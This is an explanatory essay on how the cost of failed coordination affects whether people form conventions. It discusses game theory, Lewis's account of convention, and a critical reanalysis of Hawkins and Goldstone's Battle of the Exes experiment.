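# How the stakes of failed coordination shape the use of conventions, and what this means for cooperative machines

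## What is the difference between following a convention and coordinating on the fly?

Drivers on a two-way road avoid head-on collisions by keeping to one side, the right in the United States and the left in Britain and Australia. People walking through a crowded market also want to avoid collisions, but they mostly do so without a rule. Each walker watches whoever is coming the other way and steps around them. Keeping to the right is a convention, which is a regular way of solving a recurring problem. People follow a convention because they expect others to, and it could have been different. Dodging in a crowd is spontaneous coordination, in which people solve the problem afresh each time by adjusting to one another.

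Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, proposed that people rely on a convention on the road but manage without one in the market because the stakes differ. By stakes they mean here what the parties lose when they fail to coordinate. Drivers who choose badly may die, while pedestrians suffer a bump and some embarrassment. Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), who built a computer model of the idea in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, put the pedestrian's side more starkly. They held that where failure does little harm, people can safely rely on reactive avoidance, which means sensing that someone is approaching and turning away. *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, a review by Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, suggests a somewhat broader account in which strong norms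 emerge only when working things out from scratch each time would be too burdensome or too inefficient. A very frequent problem might therefore lead to a convention even if each single failure were harmless.

Two examples are weak evidence for this argument. Cars also differ from pedestrians in speed and in how sharply they can turn, and the police enforce lanes, so the severity of a crash is only one of several possible explanations. Isolating its effect requires a situation where the payoffs can change while everything else stays the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, provides such situations.

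### Coordination games and equilibria

Freire and colleagues describe a game called "choosing sides", in which two drivers meet in the middle of a narrow road and each must swerve left or right. They pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, and they crash otherwise. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second is the second driver's.

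| | Second driver goes left | Second driver goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver goes left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver goes right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

This is a coordination game, in which each party's best choice depends on the other's and some combinations of choices leave both worse off. It has two equilibria, which are combinations where neither party could do better by changing only their own choice. If both drivers are going left, a driver who switches alone drops from 10 to 0, and the same holds if both are going right.

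Both equilibria are equally good, so a driver can know the whole payoff table, and know that the other driver knows it too, and still have no reason to pick one side over the other. The driver also needs an expectation about which side the other driver will choose.

### Lewis's account of a convention

David Lewis based his account of conventions on games of this kind in *Convention* (1969). According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), his account is still arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis's first, rough definition applies to a group of people who repeatedly face the same coordination problem. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. His fuller definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), also requires that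 all this be common knowledge in the group (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), and that there be a rival regularity that would have worked if people had conformed to it instead.

A convention in this sense sustains itself. I drive on the right because I expect you to, you do it for the same reason, and each of us gives other people more reason to expect it. A convention is also arbitrary, in the limited sense that at least one alternative would have worked. For Lewis, an alternative only has to be good enough that each person would follow it if everyone else did, and it need not be as good as the convention itself.

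What about the police, who fine people for driving on the wrong side? Lewis thought they made no important difference. If everyone else drove on the left, a sane driver would go left too and risk the fine. The punishment is superfluous where it agrees with the convention, and the fear of a crash outweighs it where it does not. (People do also condemn wrong-side driving as reckless, and some philosophers object that Lewis left out this sense that one *ought* to conform. Lewis's reply was that conventions tend to become norms, because anyone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences as well as their own.)

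Another of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, his home town, where for years the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. If both parties rang back, neither got through, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled into a convention that the original caller would ring back. So a convention can assign people different roles, provided that everyone can tell which role is theirs.

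### The Battle of the Exes

Neither driver in the choosing-sides game cares which side they end up on, but people often do prefer one outcome to another. Hawkins and Goldstone studied a game with some conflict built in, which they call the Battle of the Exes. Two exes take their coffee break at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, the one at the better shop gets a payoff of *a* and the one at the worse shop gets *b*, where *a* > *b* > 0. If they run into each other at either shop, the break is ruined and both get nothing.

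| | Second ex: better shop | Second ex: worse shop |
|---|---|---|
| **First ex: better shop** | 0, 0 | *a*, *b* |
| **First ex: worse shop** | *b*, *a* | 0, 0 |

Here "stakes" could mean several things. The loss from failure is *a* plus *b*, the total the pair forgo by meeting. The payoff gap is *a* minus *b*, the difference between the better and the worse share when they coordinate, and it measures how much their interests conflict. The overall scale is the size of all the payoffs together, which changes if the same game pays out in dollars instead of cents. These can change together, since raising *a* alone increases both the loss from failure and the payoff gap.

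If the exes play only once, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, called pure equilibria, the players make definite choices. The first ex gets the good coffee and the second gets the bad, or the reverse. Nobody wants to deviate, because the person with the bad coffee would get nothing by switching to the better shop. No coffee goes to waste, but one of them does worse, and if the pair repeat the arrangement every day, that person does worse every day.

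The remaining equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player picks a shop at random. The odds depend on how much better the good coffee is, and they make each player's expected payoff the same at either shop, so neither gains by changing. This equilibrium treats the players alike, but they choose the same shop so often that each earns less on average than *b*, which is what the player who always gives way earns in a pure equilibrium.

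When the choice is repeated, better arrangements become possible, and Hawkins and Goldstone point to two that are fair and waste nothing. One is turn-taking, where one ex gets the good coffee today and the other gets it tomorrow. The other uses a public signal. Suppose the shops are carts, and each morning chance decides which of two street corners gets the cart with the good coffee. If one ex always goes to the north corner and the other always goes to the south corner, they never meet, and in the long run they get the good coffee equally often. Neither has to remember who had it last. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players' choices are tied to an event that both can observe. A traffic light works on the same principle.

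Both arrangements fit Lewis's description of a convention. Once either is in place, a player who alone departs from it causes a collision and gets nothing. Each could also have been different, since the pair could have started the alternation with the other player or swapped corners.

Taking turns also reduces the conflict. Lewis confined his account to situations in which common interest predominates, meaning that the differences between people's payoffs within any one outcome are small compared with some of the differences between outcomes. A single round of the Battle of the Exes fits that condition less well as the gap between *a* and *b* grows. But two people who take turns each average halfway between *a* and *b*, whoever went first, so over a long series they have very little to fight over. They must first settle into taking turns, however, and each must remember the previous round.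 Hawkins and Goldstone note that it is unclear how turn-taking would fare among strangers paired at random, whereas keeping to the right works between drivers who have never met.

### Two time scales

The table for the Battle of the Exes leaves out time. It describes two people who choose without seeing each other and then find out what happened. Real exes might spot each other while both are walking towards the better shop, when one of them can still turn off. Each would rather give way than end up at the same shop, since *b* is better than nothing, but would prefer the other to give way, since *a* is better than *b*.

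This sort of adjustment happens within one encounter and takes seconds. Rules such as turn-taking work across encounters. They take several rounds to form, and then they settle who goes where before anyone has moved. Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) make a related distinction in *Joint Action*, their overview of how people perform physical tasks together. Some ways of coordinating depend on information the partners share as they act. For example, two people carrying a sofa can feel each other push and can predict where the other will step. Conventions depend much less on this information, since a rule about who takes the heavier end exists before anybody lifts.

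One way to tell following a convention from coordinating on the fly is by how well an onlooker could predict people's behavior before they meet. An onlooker who knows the local convention can predict which side an oncoming car will take without having seen the driver, but would find it much harder to predict which way a particular pedestrian will step.

Hawkins and Goldstone saw two ways the two time scales might affect each other. Rules learned across encounters could make each encounter smoother, because people arrive already knowing their roles. At the same time, conflict within encounters could push people to make rules, so that they don't have to repeat the same standoff every time. It may also be that people who are good at adjusting in the moment never feel the need for a rule, as the market crowd suggests.

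### Between a convention and a reflex

People without a convention sometimes reason about what to do rather than act by reflex. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. Schelling thought they had a good chance of meeting, because some place may seem obvious to both. He called such a place a focal point, an option that stands out to both parties and so helps them make the same choice without communicating.

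A focal point should be conspicuous and preferably the only one of its kind. The lost-and-found desk is no use if the store has several. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, the crossroads is the better guess because there is only one. Schelling argued that focal points work even where interests diverge. If two parachutists must find each other and the map has one obvious meeting place, the one who landed further away has to accept the longer walk, because no other place would bring them together. The exes could use a focal point too. If each worked next door to a different shop, that alone might settle who goes where, even if the result was unfair.

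A focal point requires no history between the parties, so it is not yet a convention. It also differs from reactive avoidance, because it works even when the parties cannot see each other and depends on what each thinks the other will think.

Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, try to explain how people reach tacit agreements like this so quickly. Trying to predict someone who is trying to predict you can lead to circular reasoning. They suggest that people avoid this by asking what they *would* agree on if they could talk, a process they call virtual bargaining. They contrast this with the rules of the road, which people can take for granted as part of a shared culture and need not create anew with each person they meet. However, Warwick Business School's *WBS academics propose theory of 'virtual bargaining'* uses the example of two people passing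 in a corridor and adds that manners, social status and custom can determine these bargains, so people who improvise may also be relying on conventions.

*Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) studies signals whose meaning the players settle on the spot. In its game, a sender sees which of three boxes hold bananas and which hold scorpions, but can communicate only by placing tokens on the boxes. A receiver then chooses which boxes to open. If there are two bananas and the sender has two tokens, it makes sense to mark the bananas. If the sender has only one token, and both players know there are two bananas, it makes more sense to mark the scorpion, because the receiver can then open the other two boxes. If the receiver can open only one box, it makes sense to mark a banana again. The same token can mean "open this" in one round and "avoid this" in the next. Misyak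 and colleagues call these arrangements conventions, but nothing fixed carries over from round to round, so by the definition used here they are cases of spontaneous coordination.

An improvised solution can become a convention. Lewis treated precedent as one more way for an option to stand out. If we met at a certain café yesterday by luck and need to meet again today, that café is now the obvious place. After a few repetitions we both go there as a matter of course, and we have a convention. Lewis applied the word even to two people in a rowing boat who fall into a common rhythm for a few minutes, although each is adjusting to the other the whole time. Several later philosophers have concluded that conventionality comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of them, Cailin O'Connor, as expecting "that almost everything is at least a little conventional". If that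 is right, people will seldom come to an encounter without at least part of a solution, and the stakes of failure would have to explain how much of one they bring.

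## Why would costlier failures favour a convention?

Setting up a convention takes effort, but it then prevents failures that people would have had if they had kept improvising. The worse those failures are, the sooner preventing them makes up for the effort. This seems right, but simple arithmetic shows that the outcome also depends on much else.

Suppose two people expect to meet *n* times. When they improvise, they fail to coordinate in a fraction *f* of their encounters. With a convention, they would fail in a smaller fraction *c*. Each failure costs the pair *L*, and establishing the convention costs them *K*. The convention pays if

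*n* × (*f* − *c*) × *L* > *K*

The left side is the number of failures prevented, multiplied by what each would have cost. This is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data, but we can use numbers close to a real case. In Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment with the Battle of the Exes, pairs who could see each other move lost about 16% of the available money to ties, so we can set *f* to 0.16. That may be too low for pairs who only improvise, since some of those pairs had settled into conventions and rarely tied. If a convention still fails in 2% of rounds (*c* = 0.02), then over 50 rounds it prevents 50 × (0.16 − 0.02) = 7 ties.

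If the two places pay 2 cents and 1 cent, a tie costs the pair 3 cents and the convention saves them 21 cents. If the places pay 4 cents and 1 cent, a tie costs 5 cents and the convention saves 35 cents. So if establishing the convention took effort equivalent to 28 cents, it would be worthwhile with payoffs of 4 and 1 but not with payoffs of 2 and 1.

Changing the other terms can matter just as much:

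| Case | *n* | *f* | *L* (cents) | Saving (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 0.16 | 3 | 21 |
| Costlier failures | 50 | 0.16 | 5 | 35 |
| More encounters | 100 | 0.16 | 3 | 42 |
| Improvising fails more often | 50 | 0.30 | 3 | 42 |
| Costlier failures, but improvising almost always works | 50 | 0.03 | 5 | 2.5 |

The last row is a problem for the idea that the stakes determine whether a convention is worth having. If improvising never failed, a convention would prevent no losses, even if a failure would be fatal. Because cars are faster and less nimble than pedestrians, drivers who improvised would fail to coordinate more often (a higher *f*), so they might need a convention even if a crash did only moderate damage.

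Hawkins and colleagues mention other conditions that fit the inequality. They suggest that people may prefer to improvise if they expect their community to be sparse and short-lived (a small *n*), or if it lacks the organisation to sustain a norm such as traffic lights (a large *K*).

The inequality also leaves out effort. Improvising takes attention even when it works. If the attention a pair spends watching each other is worth half a cent per round, a convention that makes watching unnecessary saves them another 25 cents over 50 rounds. That is more than the 21 cents saved on ties in the starting case, and the pair would save it even if ties cost nothing.

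Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, recommends that anyone choosing between a rule and case-by-case judgment minimise the sum of decision costs and error costs. He argues that firm rules, though crude, suit people who face many similar decisions. The law involves the same trade-off. A 55-mph limit is a rule, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, which leaves drivers and judges to decide what counts as excessive. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, notes that rules typically cost more to create and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is more likely to be worth creating if people will use it often.

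But two exes who aren't speaking have nobody to write a rule and announce it, as a legislature can. The inequality shows when a convention would be worth having, but a pair might meet its conditions by a wide margin and still never find one. Sunstein also warns that decision costs include boredom, stress and guilt as well as time and money, and that no simple scale measures all of these against error costs.

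### How often would the exes fail without a convention?

So far *f* has been a fixed number, but it also depends on the payoffs. The mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game provides a benchmark for a pair who choose without seeing each other, carry nothing over from earlier rounds, and randomise in the same way.

Suppose one ex goes to the better shop with probability *p*. The other ex earns *a* there, but only if the first has stayed away, so going to the better shop is worth (1 − *p*) × *a* on average. Going to the worse shop is worth *p* × *b*, because it pays only when the first ex has gone to the better one. In the mixed equilibrium these two averages are equal. Setting (1 − *p*) × *a* equal to *p* × *b* gives

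*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With payoffs of 2 and 1, each ex goes to the better shop two-thirds of the time. They choose the same shop in 5/9 of rounds, with both at the better one in 4/9 and both at the other in 1/9. They earn nothing in those rounds and a combined 3 in the remaining 4/9, so the pair averages 4/9 × 3 = 1.33 per round out of a possible 3.

With payoffs of 4 and 1, each ex chooses the better shop four-fifths of the time. They collide in 16/25 + 1/25 = 17/25 of rounds, so their expected combined payoff is 8/25 × 5 = 1.6 out of a possible 5. Doubling the value of the good coffee raises each ex's expected payoff only from 0.67 to 0.8, because they collide more often.

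Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, derive the same result for the Battle of the Sexes, the game of which the Battle of the Exes is a variation. They call going for your preferred outcome "tough" and giving way "soft". The odds that a player is tough equal the ratio of the better payoff to the worse, which they call the degree of conflict, whatever the total. In one of their examples, the two payoffs always add up to 200. Each player can expect 48 if the split is 120 and 80, but only 32 if it is 160 and 40, because the players waste more of the total when the shares are less equal.

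Putting the benchmark tie rates into the cost comparison, still with 50 rounds and *c* at 0.02, a convention saves the pair about 80 cents with payoffs of 2 and 1 and 165 cents with payoffs of 4 and 1. The costlier tie alone would have raised the saving to only about 134 cents. The remainder comes from the additional ties. (Hawkins and Goldstone's pairs tied less often than the benchmark even when they had to choose blind, but they played many rounds together and could learn.)

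### What does a convention cost to establish?

The cost *K* is harder to specify than the other terms. Lau and Mui describe one way a pair who cannot talk might arrive at turn-taking. Both choose at random until they happen to choose differently, and then they alternate. *K* therefore includes the ties that occur before their choices first differ.

The prospect of taking turns shortens the wait, because losing the first good turn matters less to a player who will get the next one. With a conflict ratio of 4 and players who value a payoff in the next round at about 78% of the same payoff now, each player goes for the better place 60% of the time while still randomising, compared with 80% in a single round. More conflict still makes players go for the better place more often and delays the start of turn-taking, though not by much in this case. Raising the ratio from 2 to 4 increases the expected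 number of ties before the first success from about 1.03 to 1.08, by Lau and Mui's formula.

This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that both players already have turn-taking in mind and recognise the first success as the cue to begin. Real players may take a while to think of taking turns, and longer to notice that the other player has thought of it too.

Ties during this learning period also cost *L* each, so *K* rises with the cost of failure. Suppose that learning the convention costs the pair *m* more ties than they would have had by improvising, plus some effort worth *E*. The convention then pays if

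(*n* × (*f* − *c*) − *m*) × *L* > *E*

In the 50-round example, the convention prevents 7 ties once it is in place. If learning it causes 4 extra ties, the pair avoids 3 ties overall, which saves 9 cents when a tie costs 3 cents and 15 cents when a tie costs 5. If the convention also takes effort worth 12 cents, it is worthwhile only at the higher cost, so costlier failures favour it, as expected. But if learning causes 8 extra ties, the pair has one more tie overall, and raising *L* increases the loss.

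High stakes can also stop people from coordinating in the first place. *One Step at a Time* (2020) reports an experiment with groups of four in which one member who stopped contributing could spoil the outcome for everyone. The stake was the contribution each member put at risk. Over two-thirds of the groups that began with a low stake coordinated successfully at that level. Among groups that began with a high stake, 16.6% succeeded in one version of the experiment and 30% in another. Groups that failed rarely recovered. Unlike in the Battle of the Exes, everyone had to do the same thing and nobody had to accept a worse place, but the results still give reason to doubt that *K* stays constant as *L* rises.

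In a large population, *K* also includes the effort of giving up old habits. Physicists who work with relativity have two ways of assigning plus and minus signs to time and space in their equations. Both lead to the same predictions, yet neither has become universal. Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, classified 22,500 papers by the signs they use and found that physicists tend to stick to one choice in the papers they write alone. When co-authors with opposite preferences write together, the last-named author, often a senior one, most often prevails. This settles the choice for that paper without changing anyone's habits. Perhaps mismatches between papers cause too little trouble to justify a field-wide change. However, Gautheron did not measure that trouble or the effort of switching, and also found that preferences differ between research areas,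 where one choice may suit the calculations better.

### Three meanings of "stakes"

A higher cost of failure, a wider payoff gap and a larger overall scale have different effects on the exes.

*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) restates the standard result that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number leaves that player's best responses, and therefore the equilibria, unchanged. If the exes play for 200 and 100 cents instead of 2 and 1, each still chooses the better shop two-thirds of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and they tie in 5/9 of rounds, as before.

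The cost comparison can nevertheless change with scale. When cents become dollars, ties during learning become a hundred times as expensive, and so do the ties that the convention later prevents, but the effort *E* does not grow with them. A pair who come out 3 ties ahead would gain 9 cents in the small game, which may not be worth any thought, and 9 dollars in the large one. So if people form more conventions when every payoff grows in proportion, it is probably because they find it worth the effort to think, remember and persist.

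Widening the gap between the shares changes the equilibrium if it raises the ratio of the larger share to the smaller. Going from 2 and 1 to 4 and 1 moves *p* from 2/3 to 4/5. Going from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 doubles the gap in cents but leaves *p* at 2/3, because the ratio is the same.

The comparison between roads and markets is about the cost of failure, since drivers have no better side of the road to compete for.

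### Two changes at once

Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment compared payoffs of 2 and 1 cents with payoffs of 4 and 1. They defined the stakes as the difference between the payoffs, *a* − *b*, and wrote that failing to coordinate costs players more when this difference is larger. Freire and colleagues likewise distinguish the high and low conditions by the size of the difference between rewards. A larger difference did make a tie costlier in this experiment, but only because the lower payoff was 1 cent in both conditions. The pair's loss from a tie rose from 3 cents to 5, and the difference between the payoffs rose from 1 cent to 3. If high-stakes pairs form more stable conventions, either the larger loss or the larger difference could be responsible.

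It also matters who bears the additional loss. Suppose both players head for the better place and neither yields. The player who should have yielded loses the 1 cent that the worse place would have paid, whether the better place pays 2 cents or 4. The other player loses 4 cents instead of 2, and so bears the whole increase. A player deciding whether to yield therefore has no more to lose from a standoff than before, but has more to gain by holding out, since winning now pays 3 cents more than yielding instead of 1. In a single round, then, the "high stakes" version mostly gives people a stronger reason to hold out.

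Over a series of rounds, players who would otherwise share the better place equally each lose an average of 1.5 cents per tie when the payoffs are 2 and 1 cents, and 2.5 cents when they are 4 and 1. Raising the higher payoff therefore gives someone who thinks about the whole series a stronger reason to want a convention. The same change could also make players compete harder for the better place in the current round.

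### What would a clean test vary?

Separating the explanations takes more than two sets of payoffs. In all the games below, a tie pays nothing.

| Payoffs (better, worse) | Pair's loss from a tie | Payoff gap | Loss to the player who should have yielded | Chance of going for the better place in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4, 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 3, 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3/5 |
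| 4, 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |

The game with payoffs of 3 and 2 helps separate the effect of the pair's cost of failure from that of the conflict over the better place. A tie costs the pair 5 cents, as it does with payoffs of 4 and 1, but the gap between the payoffs is only 1 cent. If the pair's cost of failure is what matters, players should form conventions about as readily in both games, and more readily than with payoffs of 2 and 1. If they form conventions readily only with payoffs of 4 and 1, the conflict over the better place is the cause.

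Even this does not fully isolate the effect of the pair's loss. Raising the payoffs from 2 and 1 cents to 3 and 2 keeps the gap at 1 cent but lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5, which means less conflict in Lau and Mui's sense. Raising them to 4 and 2 instead keeps the ratio but doubles the gap. No choice of payoffs can raise the pair's loss while holding both the gap and the ratio constant, because any two of these quantities determine *a* and *b*. An experimenter would have to run several comparisons and see which explanation fits all the results. The number of rounds should also stay the same. Hawkins and Goldstone's low-stakes pairs played 60 rounds and their high-stakes pairs 50, to bring total earnings closer together.

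Another approach is to fine people for failing. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, paid pairs of participants $0.50 each for independently giving the same name to a picture, and took $0.25 from each if the names differed. Both players earned the same amount whenever they succeeded, so an experimenter could raise the fine without creating a gap between their payoffs.

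In the Battle of the Exes, a 1-cent fine for ties with payoffs of 2 and 1 leads to the same equilibria as payoffs of 3 and 2 with no fine, because adding 1 cent to every payoff turns the first game into the second. People may still react more strongly to losing a cent than to missing out on one, so it is worth trying both versions. Centola and Baronchelli did not let participants go into debt, so anyone with a balance of zero lost nothing by failing to coordinate. To make failures costly before a convention has formed, an experimenter would need to give players some money at the start.

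## What happened when the payoffs were changed in a real-time game?

Hawkins and Goldstone's experiment raised the pair's cost of failure and the payoff gap together, so it falls short of the clean design just described. It is still the main evidence that the stakes decide whether people form conventions. About half of the pairs could also watch each other move and change course, which most coordination experiments don't allow.

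Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 568 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paired them up as they arrived. Each of the 284 pairs played one of four versions of the Battle of the Exes. The better place paid either 2 or 4 cents, and the worse place always paid 1. With each set of payoffs, some pairs played in real time (the paper calls this "dynamic") and others chose simultaneously ("ballistic"). Everyone kept the same partner throughout. The researchers left out pairs in which someone quit or let five or more rounds go by without responding, and their main comparisons cover 223 pairs.

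### How a round worked

Each player steered a coloured triangle across a screen towards one of two circles, one at the top and one at the bottom. Labels showed each circle's payoff, and the position of the better circle was randomised at the start of every round. The triangles began on opposite sides of the screen, each equally far from both circles.

In the real-time condition, players secretly picked a first destination during a three-second countdown. Both triangles then set off at the same fixed speed, moving 10 pixels every two-thirds of a second. A player could click on a new destination at any moment, and the partner saw the turn at once. A direct run of about 120 pixels took around eight seconds, so players had plenty of time to see where their partner was heading. Hawkins and Goldstone made the movement slow so that a poor internet connection or clumsy mouse control would not decide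 who won.

In the simultaneous condition, players clicked on a circle without knowing their partner's choice. They then watched the triangles travel there and could not intervene.

If one player reached a circle while any part of the other's triangle was inside the thin ring around it, they tied and neither earned anything. Otherwise the player who arrived first got that circle's payoff, and the partner got the other payoff, wherever the partner was. So a player could give way just by staying out of the ring around the better circle. Someone who held out almost to the end and then turned away earned as much as someone who had headed for the worse circle from the start. Players therefore lost very little by coordinating on the fly, whereas a driver who swerves at the last second may still crash.

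### Efficiency, fairness and stability

Hawkins and Goldstone scored each pair on three measures. Efficiency is the money the pair earned divided by the most they could have earned. Ties were the only way to lose money, so an efficiency of 0.84 means the pair tied in 16% of rounds. Fairness compares how often each player got the better payoff, by dividing the smaller count by the larger. If one player got it 30 times and the other 15, fairness is 0.5. Fairness is 1 if both players got it equally often and 0 if one player always got it.

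Stability is how well earlier rounds predict the next one. Hawkins and Goldstone measured it by surprisal, the negative logarithm of an event's probability. In base 2, an event that is certain has a surprisal of 0, one with a one-half chance has a surprisal of 1, and one with a one-quarter chance has a surprisal of 2.

A lower average surprisal means a more stable pattern. If a pair takes turns perfectly, anyone who knows who got the better payoff last time can be sure who will get it next, so the average is 0. If the players swap nine times out of ten and otherwise repeat the last outcome, it is about 0.47. If a coin toss decides every round, it is 1.

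Hawkins and Goldstone scored every pair in two ways, by who got the better payoff and by which circle each player went to, and kept the lower score. They needed the second score because chance decides which circle pays more, so a pair in which each player always goes to the same circle would look random on the first. A low score does not always mean a good arrangement, because a pair would be perfectly predictable if one player took the better payoff every time or if the two tied in every round.

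The averages were as follows:

| Condition | Payoffs (cents) | Pairs | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 2, 1 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Real-time | 4, 1 | 69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Simultaneous | 2, 1 | 52 | about 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous | 4, 1 | 56 | about 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Seeing each other roughly halved ties, from about 30% of rounds to 16%. The payoffs did not significantly affect ties in either condition, although under the one-shot benchmark the blind pairs would have tied more often with payoffs of 4 and 1.

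The payoffs affected stability only when players could react to each other. Real-time pairs were much more predictable when they played for 4 and 1 than for 2 and 1, while simultaneous pairs were almost equally predictable on average under both sets of payoffs. Being able to see the partner therefore made behaviour more stable with payoffs of 4 and 1 but less stable with payoffs of 2 and 1. *The Coordination Gap* (2026), a paper on measuring turn-taking among artificial agents, summarises the experiment as showing that real-time play substantially increases turn-taking. That summary leaves out the payoffs, and with payoffs of 2 and 1 the real-time pairs were the least stable of all.

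One sentence in the original paper reverses the result, giving the highest surprisal for the real-time pairs with payoffs of 4 and 1 and the lowest for those with 2 and 1. The caption of a supplementary graph can be read the same way. The sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because the averages, the statistical tests and the main bar chart all match the table above.

A more serious problem is that Hawkins and Goldstone do not report what surprisal would be for pairs who chose at random. Keeping the lower of two scores lowers the average slightly even for a pair with no pattern, and estimating the probabilities from only 50 or 60 rounds can do the same. Shuffling the rounds of real pairs or simulating random pairs would have provided a baseline. Without one, we can tell that a surprisal of 0.56 reflects more orderly play than 0.71, but not whether 0.71 reflects a loose convention or hardly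 any.

The pairs with payoffs of 2 and 1 also played 60 rounds instead of 50, which could have affected the result in either direction. More rounds leave more time after a convention has formed, which should lower average surprisal, but chance patterns are more likely to look like real ones in a shorter series. The number of rounds probably does not explain the result, because the simultaneous pairs had the same difference in rounds and their scores hardly differed.

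### Stable pairs did not tie less

In the real-time condition, pairs with more stable conventions did not fail less often, although we would expect them to if people form conventions to prevent failures. Pairs tied in 16% of rounds with either set of payoffs (about 10 ties in 60 rounds with one set and 8 in 50 with the other). The more stable group also earned no larger share of the available money.

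The pairs with payoffs of 4 and 1 may have tied more at first and less later, so that the totals came out even. Hawkins and Goldstone's paper gives only the total number of ties, which is not enough to confirm this, but it also gives a measure of conflict for each round.

When both players head for the better circle, one of them often gives up and turns away, which Hawkins and Goldstone call peeling off. They measure the fraction of the round that passes before this happens. The fraction is 0 if the players set off for different circles, 0.5 if one turns away halfway through, and 1 if neither turns away. Any convention should lower it, because players who know whose turn it is don't need to compete for the better circle.

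In the first 14% of the game, roughly the first seven or eight rounds, players held out longer when the payoffs were 4 and 1 than when they were 2 and 1. After the first 26% of the game, players with payoffs of 4 and 1 gave way sooner. Conflict rose again in the last few rounds when the payoffs were 2 and 1, but not when they were 4 and 1. Players could see how many rounds remained, and someone with no future rounds to protect has little reason not to try for the better payoff. Pairs with payoffs of 4 and 1 kept to their arrangements even though they had more to gain by doing this.

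Hawkins and Goldstone infer that greater conflict at the start led to quicker and longer-lasting conventions. The early conflict fits the stronger incentive to hold out that came with the wider payoff gap, so the gap may have mattered more than the cost of failure. Their explanation also requires that the pairs who fought hardest in the early rounds were the ones who later settled down. The reversal does not show this, because it is only a comparison between groups.

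The statistical evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks. The tests compared individual rounds, 795 early in the game and 4,384 later, but these came from only 115 pairs. A pair that has settled into taking turns contributes dozens of nearly identical scores, and treating these as independent observations makes chance differences look more significant than they are. Comparing one average per pair would have been safer. Hawkins and Goldstone also placed the boundary between early and late around the point where the two curves crossed, but they report that the result held when they moved the two periods further apart.

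### The canalization explanation

The ability to react made people more regular with one set of payoffs and less regular with another. Hawkins and Goldstone propose an explanation that they call social canalization, based on an analogy with evolution. A single round corresponds to the lifetime of an organism, and a series of rounds to many generations.

The analogy draws on two biological processes. One is genetic assimilation, in which a trait that began as a response to the environment becomes hereditary. For example, exposing fruit fly embryos to ether causes some of them to develop a second thorax. If experimenters breed only from those flies, within 20 generations some of their descendants develop a second thorax without any ether. Hawkins and Goldstone think something similar happened with payoffs of 4 and 1. Players at first settled each dispute by watching who turned away. The results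 of these disputes gradually became a rule, which players could then follow without a dispute.

The other process is canalization. If an organism can reliably learn something during its lifetime, there is less pressure for its genes to encode it. Similarly, players with payoffs of 2 and 1 who could see each other avoided most ties by turning away in time, so they had little need for a rule. Players who chose blind could not do this and had to rely on earlier rounds, which would explain why they were more predictable than real-time players with the same payoffs.

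In a conference abstract from the same year, *The Emergence of Conventions*, Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues (2016) restated the conclusion, adding that pressure to establish shared expectations increases when stakes are high "or information is scarce". The scarcity condition accounts for the blind pairs' results, but it cannot explain all the results in the table, because the most stable pairs could see each other.

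The analogy shows how both outcomes could occur but does not predict which one will, and Hawkins and Goldstone proposed it after seeing their results. To test it, someone would have to change the pressure on players in another way and see whether conventions get stronger. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that the number of rounds, the difficulty of establishing a convention and existing social arrangements for coordinating should all matter.

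Hawkins and Goldstone also cite *Conversation, co-ordination and convention* (Garrod and Doherty, 1994), which studied how groups playing a maze game developed shared ways of describing things. They report that some participants kept the same partner while others switched every round, and that those who switched formed stronger conventions in the long run. On the canalization account, people who keep changing partners cannot rely on getting used to one person, so they have more need of a rule that works with everybody.

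This fits, but it isn't direct evidence about stakes, because Garrod and Doherty changed who people played with and not how much they lost from a misunderstanding. Changing partners probably makes improvising fail more often, and it makes a convention useful in more encounters. In the previous section's comparison, either effect could favour a convention even if people lost very little from each failure.

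### What two sets of small payoffs can show

The sums of money were tiny. At the average efficiency, a real-time player earned about 76 cents over the whole game with payoffs of 2 and 1, and about $1.05 with payoffs of 4 and 1. Even this small difference changed behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how people act when they risk a car crash, which they may not treat as a larger version of losing a few cents.

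With only two sets of payoffs, we also cannot tell whether stability rises steadily with the stakes, jumps at some threshold, or falls again once the stakes are high enough.

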